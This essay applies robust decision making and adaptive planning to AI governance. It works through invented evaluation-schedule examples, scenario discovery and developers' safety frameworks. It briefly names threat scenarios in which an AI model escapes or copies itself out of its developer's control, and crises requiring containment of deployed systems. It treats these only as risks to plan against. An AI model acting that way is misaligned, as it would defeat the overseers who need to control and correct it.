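When experts disagree widely, the report should show their individual estimates, because the method of averaging can determine the decision without anyone noticing. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at one in a thousand and another at one in a million. The ordinary average is about one in 2,000. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about one in 32,000. If the developer should withhold the model whenever the chance is above one in 10,000, it would withhold the model using the ordinary average but release it using the geometric mean.

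## Testing policies against many possible futures

If a decision depends on how someone averages two experts' guesses, analysts may do better to start with the plans than with the guesses. In **robust decision making** (RDM), one of the main DMDU methods, they test each plan against thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They don't estimate how likely those conditions are until the end. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

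The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British fleet set out on a long voyage to retake them. Sceptics at RAND challenged supporters of combat simulations to forecast the war before the fleet arrived. The supporters declined, explaining that they used their models for insight rather than prediction. The sceptics wondered what insight from a model was worth if nobody could trust its predictions.

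In 1993 RAND's Steve Bankes offered an answer by separating two uses of a model. A consolidative model gathers the known facts, and researchers can use it as a stand-in for the real world once they have checked it against reality. In **exploratory modelling**, analysts run a model many times with different assumptions to see what each would imply, without treating any of them as correct. A simulation that can't predict a war might still show that a fleet would lose if its missile defences worked half as well as its commanders expected.

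### How the procedure works

An RDM analysis has five steps, which analysts usually repeat several times:

1. List the uncertain factors, the options and the measures of success, and build a model that links them.
2. Run every option through thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors.
3. Find the conditions that best separate the futures in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds.
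4. Revise the options to deal with those conditions, and test them again.
5. Show decision-makers what each option gains and gives up.

Analysts call the third step **scenario discovery**. They derive scenarios from the test results, so each one describes a way a particular plan could fail. In ordinary scenario planning, people write a few stories about the future before testing a plan against them.

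An early RDM study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts kept only combinations of input values that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, then picked 1,611 futures that differed from each other as much as possible. Mid-21st-century emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures. A tax combined with a subsidy was robust across them.

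Analysts also have to decide how to measure robustness. Many count the futures in which an option gives an acceptable result. Others use minimax regret, which depends only on the future where an option does worst compared with the alternatives. The two measures can rank the same options differently, so it is best to choose one before seeing the results, or to report both.

### A worked example: when to repeat an assessment

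Suppose a developer has to decide how often to run full assessments of its models, and wants the models' ability to grow no more than fourfold between them. The numbers in this example are invented.

Two quantities are uncertain. The first, d, is the time ability takes to double, which could be anywhere from 2 to 12 months. The second, r, is the number of times training compute doubles for each doubling of ability, which could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2. If r is below 1, part of the growth in ability comes from sources that training compute doesn't measure, such as better training methods.

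The developer is considering two schedules. It could run an assessment every six months, or whenever training compute has grown fourfold since the last one. The growth in ability between assessments would be:

every six months: 2^(6/d)

at each fourfold rise in compute: 4^(1/r)

Six-monthly testing meets the limit unless ability doubles in under three months. If ability doubles every two months, it grows eightfold between assessments. The compute schedule avoids this problem because its formula does not include the doubling time, d. If compute grows faster when progress speeds up, the assessments become more frequent. However, the compute schedule breaks the limit whenever r is below 1. If r is 0.5, ability grows 16-fold while compute grows fourfold.

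The developer could also combine the two policies and test at whichever point comes first. Ability then grows between assessments by the smaller of the two figures, so the combination fails only if ability doubles in under three months and also outpaces compute.

Suppose an analyst runs all three schedules through 10,000 futures, spread evenly over both ranges. Six-monthly testing breaks the limit in about 10% of them, the compute schedule in about 33%, and the combination in about 3%. The combination needs an average of 2.2 assessments a year, only about 8% more than six-monthly testing, because the six-month date comes first in most futures.

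### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

In this example, a little algebra shows where each schedule fails. Algebra would not be enough with 30 uncertain factors, so analysts use a computer to search for the pattern of failures. They usually use the **Patient Rule Induction Method** (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

PRIM starts with a "box" that contains every future. According to TMIP-EMAT, an exploratory modelling tool for transport planners, the program then tries several slightly smaller boxes, keeps the one that best concentrates the cases of interest, and repeats from there. It makes each smaller box by cutting a thin slice off one end of one factor's range. The method is "patient" because each slice is small, so a single bad cut does little damage.

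For the combined schedule, about 3.3% of the futures in the first box are failures. Cutting off the tenth of futures with the slowest growth in ability removes no failures and raises their share to 3.7%, whereas cutting off the tenth with the fastest growth would remove all of them. After about 32 good cuts, almost all the futures left in the box have d below 3 and r below 1.

The developer can then describe this box in ordinary words. The plan fails if ability starts doubling in under three months and compute doesn't keep up, for example because someone finds a much better way to train models on the same hardware. A manager can discuss whether that is plausible without looking at 10,000 simulations.

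Analysts judge a box by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, so high coverage means the analyst misses few failures. Density, as TMIP-EMAT defines it, is the share of cases in the box that are of interest (here, failures), so high density means few false alarms. Shrinking the box raises density but lowers coverage.

Real results are messier than the worked example, where a neat rectangular pattern means one box can do well on both density and coverage. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to a widely used software package, applies PRIM to 882 simulated cases, of which 89 are of interest. The first box contains 45 cases, all of them of interest, so its density is 100%, but its coverage is only 51%. It also restricts six factors, which is a lot for a decision-maker to keep in mind. An analyst could look for a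 second box among the remaining cases, or choose a larger and simpler first box that includes some cases that are not of interest. When a failure could be very harmful, the larger box is usually the better choice, because people may stop discussing dangers outside the box.

### Revising the schedule and comparing costs

Once the developer knows where the combination fails, it can look for a better policy. It could drop the compute trigger and test every four months, or keep the combination but require an assessment each time compute doubles instead of each time it quadruples.

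| Schedule | Futures in which it breaks the limit | Largest growth between assessments | Average assessments per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 10% | 8 times | 2 | 2 |
| Each fourfold rise in compute | 33% | 16 times | 1.3 | 0.25 to 6 |
| Six months or a fourfold rise, whichever comes first | 3% | 8 times | 2.2 | 2 to 6 |
| Every four months | 0% | 4 times | 3 | 3 |
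| Six months or a doubling of compute, whichever comes first | 0% | 4 times | 3.0 | 2 to 12 |

The table also shows that the comparison between policies can depend on how robustness is measured. Six-monthly testing and the original combination have the same worst result, eightfold growth, so someone who looked only at the worst case would have no reason to prefer the combination, even though it breaks the limit a third as often.

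Both revised schedules meet the limit in every future, at nearly identical average cost, but they perform differently outside the ranges the developer considered. If ability doubled every month, testing every four months would let it grow 16-fold between assessments, while the revised combination would still meet the limit as long as r stayed at 0.5 or more. If r fell to 0.25 and ability doubled every two months, the combination would allow eightfold growth, but the four-monthly schedule would still meet the limit.

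The four-monthly schedule is also easier to staff. In the fastest futures, the revised combination requires a full assessment every month. An evaluation like METR's would take up much of that month, so the developer might fall behind when testing mattered most. A developer with a small testing team should probably choose the fixed dates, unless it can hire more testers quickly.

Anthropic's 2024 policy also combined a compute trigger with a six-month trigger. The compute trigger was based on effective compute, which should miss less than raw compute, but a developer has to estimate it.

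### A hundred models of climate policy

RDM is much more advanced in climate research. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson et al., July 2026) compared policies across 100 models of the climate and the economy. Each model combines four published parts: one of five projections of population, growth and emissions, one of two climate models, one of two models of the cost of cutting emissions, and one of five models of the damage from warming (5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100).

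They first found the best path of emissions cuts for each model, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then calculated the regret of every policy in every model, 10,000 pairs in all, and ranked the policies by their largest regret.

The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. Peak warming under this policy averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on which model is right. Across all 10,000 pairs, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case. Rennels and colleagues also calculated a policy that maximizes the average result across all 100 models, weighted equally, and it reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years later.

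A cautious policy does better here because emitting too much carbon causes much more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and for the largest regrets the ratio is about 15. The highest regrets come mostly from scenarios in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, so the result depends heavily on including a model of such damage. Someone who thinks this model is wrong has a good reason to doubt the 2050 date.

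The 30-year gap is also less informative because Rennels and colleagues chose the robust policy from their list of 100 but calculated the equal-weights policy separately. The policy on the list with the lowest average regret also reached zero emissions in 2050, and they concluded that the form of regret makes little difference in the near term. However, the best possible result in each world doesn't depend on the policy chosen, so the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare, which is what the equal-weights policy maximizes. If both searches had the same limits, the equal-weights policy should have an average regret at least as low as the listed policy's, despite its later date. The earlier date on that measure seems to come from the short list of candidates rather than from aversion to regret, and part of the gap for minimax regret may come from the list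 too.

Rennels and colleagues also acknowledge that the study's policies don't adapt as people learn more. They had few models of the cost of cutting emissions to choose from, and both versions they used came from the same earlier model. Even so, a critic can see which parts the result depends on and replace them. This is an advantage over a single forecast, and nobody can yet do the same for AI.

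### How far RDM has got with AI

*Rebooting AI Governance* (Reddel, August 2023) contains the most detailed plan for using these methods on AI. It proposes a simulation in which governments, companies, civil society groups and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. A search program would look for combinations of policies that do well in especially bad futures, and analysts would then test those combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. The program would keep several goals separate, such as safety and economic output, and show the trade-offs between them instead of combining them into one score.

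Reddel gives two examples, fairness between demographic groups and the risk that AI causes human extinction, but calls them a very rough and preliminary attempt. The hard part is writing the simulation's rules, which for extinction must specify how a company responds to a new regulation, how fast its models improve as a result, and how those models might then escape control.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the same ideas to developers' existing safety policies. Mengesha credits these policies with clear internal triggers and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. Their weakness is that each policy covers one company's decisions and treats each kind of danger separately. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or responses in current policies for cases such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's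 control but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures.

According to Mengesha, plans that rely on an agreed forecast tend to fail, either because the parties can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or because they agree and the forecast turns out to be wrong. Mengesha suggests RDM as the alternative but does not run an RDM analysis, and the paper's main proposal is a registry of planned responses that needs no simulation. The criticism of developers' policies is plausible, but it is based on reading them rather than testing them across many futures.

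In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, Drescher (2026) reported having seen no computational exploratory modelling in the field as of June 2026. Drescher compares ordinary scenario planning to planning a whole game of the board game Othello around the opponent's most likely moves, then having to improvise as soon as the opponent makes an unlikely one. An RDM analyst would instead test simple strategies in billions of games to find where each one starts to lose.

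Drescher proposes a shared, open-source model that think tanks could adapt and use to generate tens of thousands of futures. It might vary whether China blockades Taiwan, whether Taiwan's chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government restricts exports of chipmaking machines. Even four such factors with three possibilities each give 81 combinations, more than any group of experts will discuss one by one. Drescher acknowledges that think tanks using the same base model may all miss the same danger, whereas their mistakes would differ if they worked separately.

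No full RDM analysis of policy for frontier models seems to have appeared since. The closest computational work, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), simulates an organisation deciding how much authority to give an AI system. It compares several rules when the system's behaviour is reliable, noisy, improving or getting worse. The proposed rule withdraws authority when the evidence deteriorates and can restore it later. Like RDM, the paper tests rules under different conditions, but these conditions concern one system's reliability, not the wider effects of AI.

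RAND, where RDM began, has mostly explored AI crises with people instead of computers. Girven, who works on its "Day After" exercises, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. An RDM analyst would use far more scenarios, but the players can react in ways that nobody programmed, which matters when there is no trustworthy model of how governments would behave.

### Choosing the futures

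Testing a policy against thousands of futures still requires judgement, because analysts have to choose the futures. In *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, Quinn and colleagues (2020) tested how much this choice matters in the Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of rights holders compete for water. They sampled four sets of future river conditions. One stayed close to recent history, another followed climate projections, a third drew on reconstructions of the distant past, and the last covered the full range of the other three. The factors that mattered most and the users who were most secure differed between the four sets.

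The testing schedules have the same problem. The analyst spread the futures evenly over doubling times of 2 to 12 months, so 10% of them had a doubling time under three months. If the analyst instead spreads them evenly over the equivalent range of one to six doublings a year, 40% do. Testing every six months then breaks the limit more often than the compute schedule does (40% against 33%), although it looked much safer under the first method. The ranking reverses without any new evidence about AI, and both ways of sampling seem neutral.

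Counting failures across evenly spread futures therefore gives each future equal weight, even if the analyst never mentions probability. It also treats the uncertain factors as independent. The combined schedule fails in 3.3% of the first set of futures. But if a breakthrough in training methods tends to make ability grow both faster and with less compute, every future with very fast growth might also have r below 1, and the combined schedule would then fail in 10%.

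Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, accepts the criticism from within the DMDU field. Reed explains that analysts treat futures as equally likely at first, use scenario discovery to find which ones matter, and then judge their relevance with the people affected. Reed agrees that there is no strictly neutral way to explore a complex problem, and also recommends exploring different sets of futures.

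That advice is sound, and the example shows why it can work. The percentages depend on how the analyst samples the futures, but six-monthly testing fails under any sampling method when ability doubles in under three months. Analysts should therefore trust the boundaries of a box more than the share of futures inside it.

The developer can now use probabilities. Suppose a full assessment costs $1 million, and each year in which the developer breaks the limit causes $20 million in expected harm. Moving from six-monthly to four-monthly testing adds one assessment a year, so it is worthwhile if ability has more than a 5% chance of doubling in under three months. Both ways of spreading the futures give a chance above 5%.

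Cai points out that none of the methods for deep uncertainty, including minimax regret, gives policymakers a unique robust solution. RDM analysts mostly don't claim to offer one. Lempert argues for using several models, learning over time, and working out solutions with the people who will live with them. But without a single answer, a committee facing five goals and ten thousand futures may pick the chart that supports what it already wanted. Agreeing on the measures of success before the first model run would make that harder.

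### The missing model of harm

A more serious obstacle for AI is that no validated model links what AI systems can do to the harm they cause in society. The testing example avoids this problem by taking the fourfold limit as given. To justify a fourfold limit rather than a twofold or tenfold one, the developer would need to know how much more harm a model could do at each level of ability, which is disputed.

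Climate researchers disagree about damage too, but they have published several damage models that others can compare. Rennels and colleagues also used climate models calibrated with historical data. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and the SaferAI models of cyberattacks could supply only one part of a simulation.

The usual reply is that an exploratory model only has to show what would follow from assumptions people find plausible, not predict what will happen. This is a good defence when analysts use a model to look for weaknesses. If a release plan fails under one credible set of assumptions, the developer has learned something useful, even if nobody knows whether those assumptions are true.

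The defence is much weaker when a plan passes. In all 10,000 futures in the testing example, ability grows smoothly. Suppose the developer's next model is five times as capable as the last one. If it comes out between two scheduled assessments, and training it took no extra compute, no schedule in the table would require assessing it before release. Running another million futures would not reveal the problem, because the model that generates them cannot produce a jump. A person who has watched AI progress might quickly notice the problem, and the developer could fix it by also assessing every new model before release.

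Reed makes a similar point about water planning, where analysts often assume that their model is credible and relevant. Treating water users as large groups can also hide important differences. In the Colorado basin, neighbouring farmers with similar water rights can differ sharply in how exposed they are to shortages. A simulation with one typical AI developer could likewise miss a small company that has a capable model but nobody to test it.

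For now, RDM is probably most useful for narrow questions about AI where the links between causes and effects are simple enough to write down, such as how often to test or how many testers to keep on call. A developer could answer some of these with a spreadsheet. For larger questions, such as whether to restrict AI models that anyone can download, analysts would do better to build several rival models of the problem and investigate every failure they find. They should not report the share of simulated futures in which a policy succeeds as the chance that it will work.

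## Plans that change when warning signs appear

Suppose a stress test shows that a plan fails if AI ability starts doubling every two months. The developer can switch to a more expensive plan that would still work with growth that fast. Or it can use adaptive planning, which means keeping the cheaper plan, tracking how fast ability is growing, and having a replacement ready.

### How an adaptive plan works

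London's sea defences follow an adaptive plan. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has held back high tides since the early 1980s, but the sea will eventually rise too high for it. When the Environment Agency published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012, it expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100 but could not rule out 2.7 metres. Building for the worst case might prove unnecessary, but defences built only for the expected rise might fail.

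The agency therefore mapped out several sequences of actions, all of which begin with maintaining the existing walls and gates. Later steps include raising the walls, building a new barrier and, if the sea rises fast enough, closing off the river with a permanent barrage. The agency tracks ten indicators, such as sea level and the condition of the walls, and brings steps forward or delays them as these change. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

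In 2001, the policy analysts Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave set out the general method, **dynamic adaptive planning**. Planners choose a first action and ask what could make it fail. For each possible failure, they pick a signpost (an indicator to watch) and a trigger (the value at which they begin a planned change of course). In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues added a map of the possible sequences of actions and named the result **dynamic adaptive policy pathways**. Each action on the map has a tipping point after which it no longer meets its goal, so planners have to switch to another action before then. The tipping point is a condition, such as a certain sea level, so its date depends on how fast conditions change.

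| Part of the plan | Thames Estuary | AI developer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Maintain the walls and barrier | Offer the model as a filtered service |
| Signpost | Sea level | Length of hacking task the model can complete |
| Trigger | A level reached decades before the barrier fails | A length well below the dangerous one |
| Prepared next step | Raise the walls, then build a new barrier | Switch on stronger filters |
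| Point where the path ends | The barrier can no longer protect London | No available filter is strong enough |

The map also shows which early choices would rule out later ones. If councils allow houses on the land needed for a new barrier, they rule out the barrier long before anyone wants to build it.

Signposts can also give false alarms. The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, about the most that engineers think is safe in a year. But 41 of those closures were to relieve river flooding after heavy rain, so they were weak evidence of a rising sea. Planners could avoid such mistakes by using a ten-year average, but they would then take longer to notice a real change.

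### How early a trigger has to come

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond:

time from trigger to tipping point ≥ time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a developer's filters will be too weak once a model can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 48 hours. The developer tests every three months, so it may not notice for three months that a model has passed the trigger. It then needs a month to check the result, a month to decide, and four months to build better filters, which makes nine months in total. If ability doubles every d months, the highest safe trigger is:

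trigger = limit / 2^(delay / d)

The trigger should be about 20 hours if ability doubles every seven months and 10 hours if it doubles every four. If the measurements could be too low by a factor of 2.3, as with METR's time horizons, the 10-hour trigger should fall to about 4 hours.

With an early trigger, the developer will sometimes prepare for a danger that never arrives. It can reduce this waste by taking the least burdensome steps first. If it builds the filters in advance and needs only a month to switch them on, the total delay falls to six months and the 10-hour trigger can rise to 17 hours, before allowing for measurement error. The developer could therefore start building the filters at an early trigger and, because using them inconveniences users, wait until a later trigger to switch them on.

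### Anthropic's policy as an adaptive plan

AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar structure. Test results are the signposts, capability thresholds are the triggers, and stricter safeguards are the next steps. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

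The policy consisted of if-then commitments that linked model abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

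The first version also required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a threshold, and tests at least every three months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an illustration in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last almost ten months, leaving about seven after a three-month wait for the next test. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year, the buffer would last less than five months, leaving about two after the same wait.

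Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that the science of testing was too immature for it to determine how large the buffer should be, and that the shorter interval had left too little time to improve the tests. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. These are reasonable grounds for distrusting the original sixfold buffer, but without any stated buffer, outsiders can't check whether a trigger leaves enough time to act.

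A company can also change the steps it has prepared. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated its level 3 safeguards, it narrowed their security requirements so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from many people getting past the filters, and much less from theft. The argument is plausible, but a commitment is less reassuring if the company can redefine it just before it applies.

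### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. For the timing condition, this means that detection alone took longer than the gap between models.

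Competition was another reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone, citing a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

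Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for not declaring that a threshold had been crossed. Declaring it could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, while finding that the model fell just short would have required neither. Any adaptive plan has this weakness if the people who would bear the burden of the next step also decide whether the signpost has been reached. One remedy is to have outsiders decide. Anthropic mostly chose instead to reduce the consequences of declaring a crossing, though it has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews.

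The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals such as finding new ways to secure models against theft. Anthropic grades its own progress on the goals, which are not binding.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies if several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless, which is probably when a firm commitment would matter most. A later version of the policy adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider"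 pausing in other cases.

In their first reaction, Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. They believe a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk but justifies deployment anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open. They argue that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

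Williams and Freund still ended up more positive, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. From the second version on, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Keeping the promise and then using this clause would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk. Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of what Anthropic will do. They also point out that the company did not lower any existing safeguards and promised to try to match competitors' better safeguards where the cost is similar.

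They are right that a promise nobody expects a company to keep does little good. The new policy is still a weaker adaptive plan in one respect. Although it has signposts and some next steps, in most situations it no longer specifies what Anthropic will do when the available safeguards are not enough.

Rewriting the policy has not made the thresholds easier to define. In version 3.0, a model crossed the automated research threshold if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised this twice. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the overall pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. A large speedup from AI does not count if other factors slow research by as much. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven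 difficult to operationalize". By the time anyone can measure a doubled pace, there is also only half as long to respond. The policy partly allows for this by also counting a doubling that Anthropic expects.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" ability in a tracked area needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, because some dangers, such as theft of the model, exist before release. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

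Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the timing condition. It pairs each "critical capability level" with an early warning that should go off before a model reaches that level, so that the company has time to prepare. In 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies' plans therefore depend partly on what their rivals do.

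### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In an experiment published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied how people cooperate to avoid a shared disaster. They gave groups of ten people chips worth money, and each player could put some into a common pool. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every player in the group lost €15. Players could propose a target and pledge contributions beforehand, but they didn't have to keep their pledges.

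Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, even when they were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed in groups that knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips.

The incentives explain why. When the threshold is known, a player whose last chip brings the pool up to it avoids a loss of €15 by spending at most €1. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the whole group but only 15 cents to the player who pays for it. Each player therefore gains by leaving the others to pay, even though everyone would be better off if they all paid.

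In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty and found a dividing line. Groups often cooperated when the range was narrow and nearly always failed when it was wide. On the figures above, a €1 chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 15 chips. Slightly better science may therefore make no difference to cooperation unless it narrows the range to below that line.

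Mengesha argues that AI developers face the same problem, because they disagree about where the danger starts and can't see how others will respond. Mengesha also writes that uncertainty about the consequences makes cooperation collapse, but that did not happen in the 2012 experiment. So developers might cooperate without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be, if they could agree on what would cause it.

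The comparison has limits. The players knew the range and the odds, while AI experts dispute both. The players lost money only if the group contributed too little, whereas one careless AI developer might cause a disaster by itself. An AI company may also expect large profits from going further than its rivals, which makes restraint harder. But there are only a few leading developers, they deal with each other repeatedly, and governments can punish those that break an agreement. Developers can also agree on a precise limit without knowing exactly where the danger starts, much as countries set speed limits.

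### Preparing responses in advance

If developers can't agree on a threshold, they could at least tell each other what they would do in a crisis. Mengesha proposes a public Scenario Response Registry for this. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside for it. The registry would be used to look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. For example, a developer might be counting on a cloud provider to shut down a runaway model within an hour when the provider's plan allows a day.

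Governments could reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met. This would make breaking a promise more expensive, but it could bring back the problem that Williams and Freund describe. A company that loses money when it ignores a trigger has a reason to choose a trigger that is unlikely to be met, or to deny that it has been met. Bonds would work best with triggers that outsiders can measure.

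Mengesha recognises that companies might file plans they cannot carry out, that the scenarios might be too narrow, and that industry or officials might influence which ones are chosen. Regular exercises would expose some of the unworkable plans. The registry could start small, within one country or a group of developers, because each filed plan removes some uncertainty about how others will respond.

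Governments also need to prepare steps in advance. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tested a way to choose them in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026). Britain had prepared for an influenza pandemic, which topped its official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not account for how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore asked which government abilities would be useful in many different crises, without ranking the crises by likelihood.

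The researchers wrote 28 scenarios covering biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. To vary the scenarios, they chose three either-or features for each kind of crisis, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for different combinations of them. They also listed 65 actions a government might need to take. For each action, they asked whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rated how effective it would be and how much harm it would do to others.

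The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when the team counted only actions that would change the course of a crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, so a rule that counts the scenarios where an action helps will rank it highly even if it rarely decides the outcome. A government should probably start with coordination because it is cheap, but it would still need the power to shut a system down.

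Officials could improvise only one of the 13 abilities in most cases. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, with no substitutes, so lacking any one could make the response fail. These ratings came from a small research team judging actions that governments have mostly never attempted, and Mengesha and colleagues themselves consider the rankings tentative. Their method identifies what a government should prepare but sets no triggers for using those preparations.

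### Perplexity as a shared signpost

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated which signpost AI companies should share. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed **perplexity**, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely next word fragments. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The proposal is in effect an adaptive plan for the whole industry, in which companies would agree on limits to the loss and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

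OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea of agreed limits on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted companies to have safeguards in place before each step up in ability.

Perplexity has advantages as a signpost. A developer can measure it before the later stages of training and forecast it even earlier, so it gives more warning than a test of the finished model. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who preferred it to compute for this reason. Perplexity also seems to track ability to some extent. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports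 that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability, but a trigger based on loss alone would treat them as equally capable because both have a loss of about 0.904.

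Companies could also respond to a limit on how far they may lower the loss by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Loss would then stay the same while the model's abilities kept rising. This is a strong objection to using loss by itself, but a much weaker one to using it alongside tests of the finished model, because a company could be required to stop at whichever limit it reached first. Shifting effort to reinforcement learning would then gain it little.

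Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. An outside body could fix this by testing every model on the same unpublished text. It would also need to measure loss per character, since models divide text into fragments of different sizes.

The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay included outside checks, whereas Kaplan's reply proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies. Without such checks, a company would decide for itself whether it had reached a limit and whether its monitoring was good enough to go past it. Anthropic's old policy shows how hard it is for a company to make these judgments honestly when doing so would hurt its business.

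Other signposts may be more directly connected to harm. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. A rising share of automated research could be an early sign of faster progress, visible before the pace doubles, but companies would have to agree on how to count it. Loss is easier to measure but less directly connected to harm. It would be a reasonable trigger for modest steps, such as extra testing and preparing safeguards, while a decision to stop development should also depend on what the finished model can do and how well its developer can control it.

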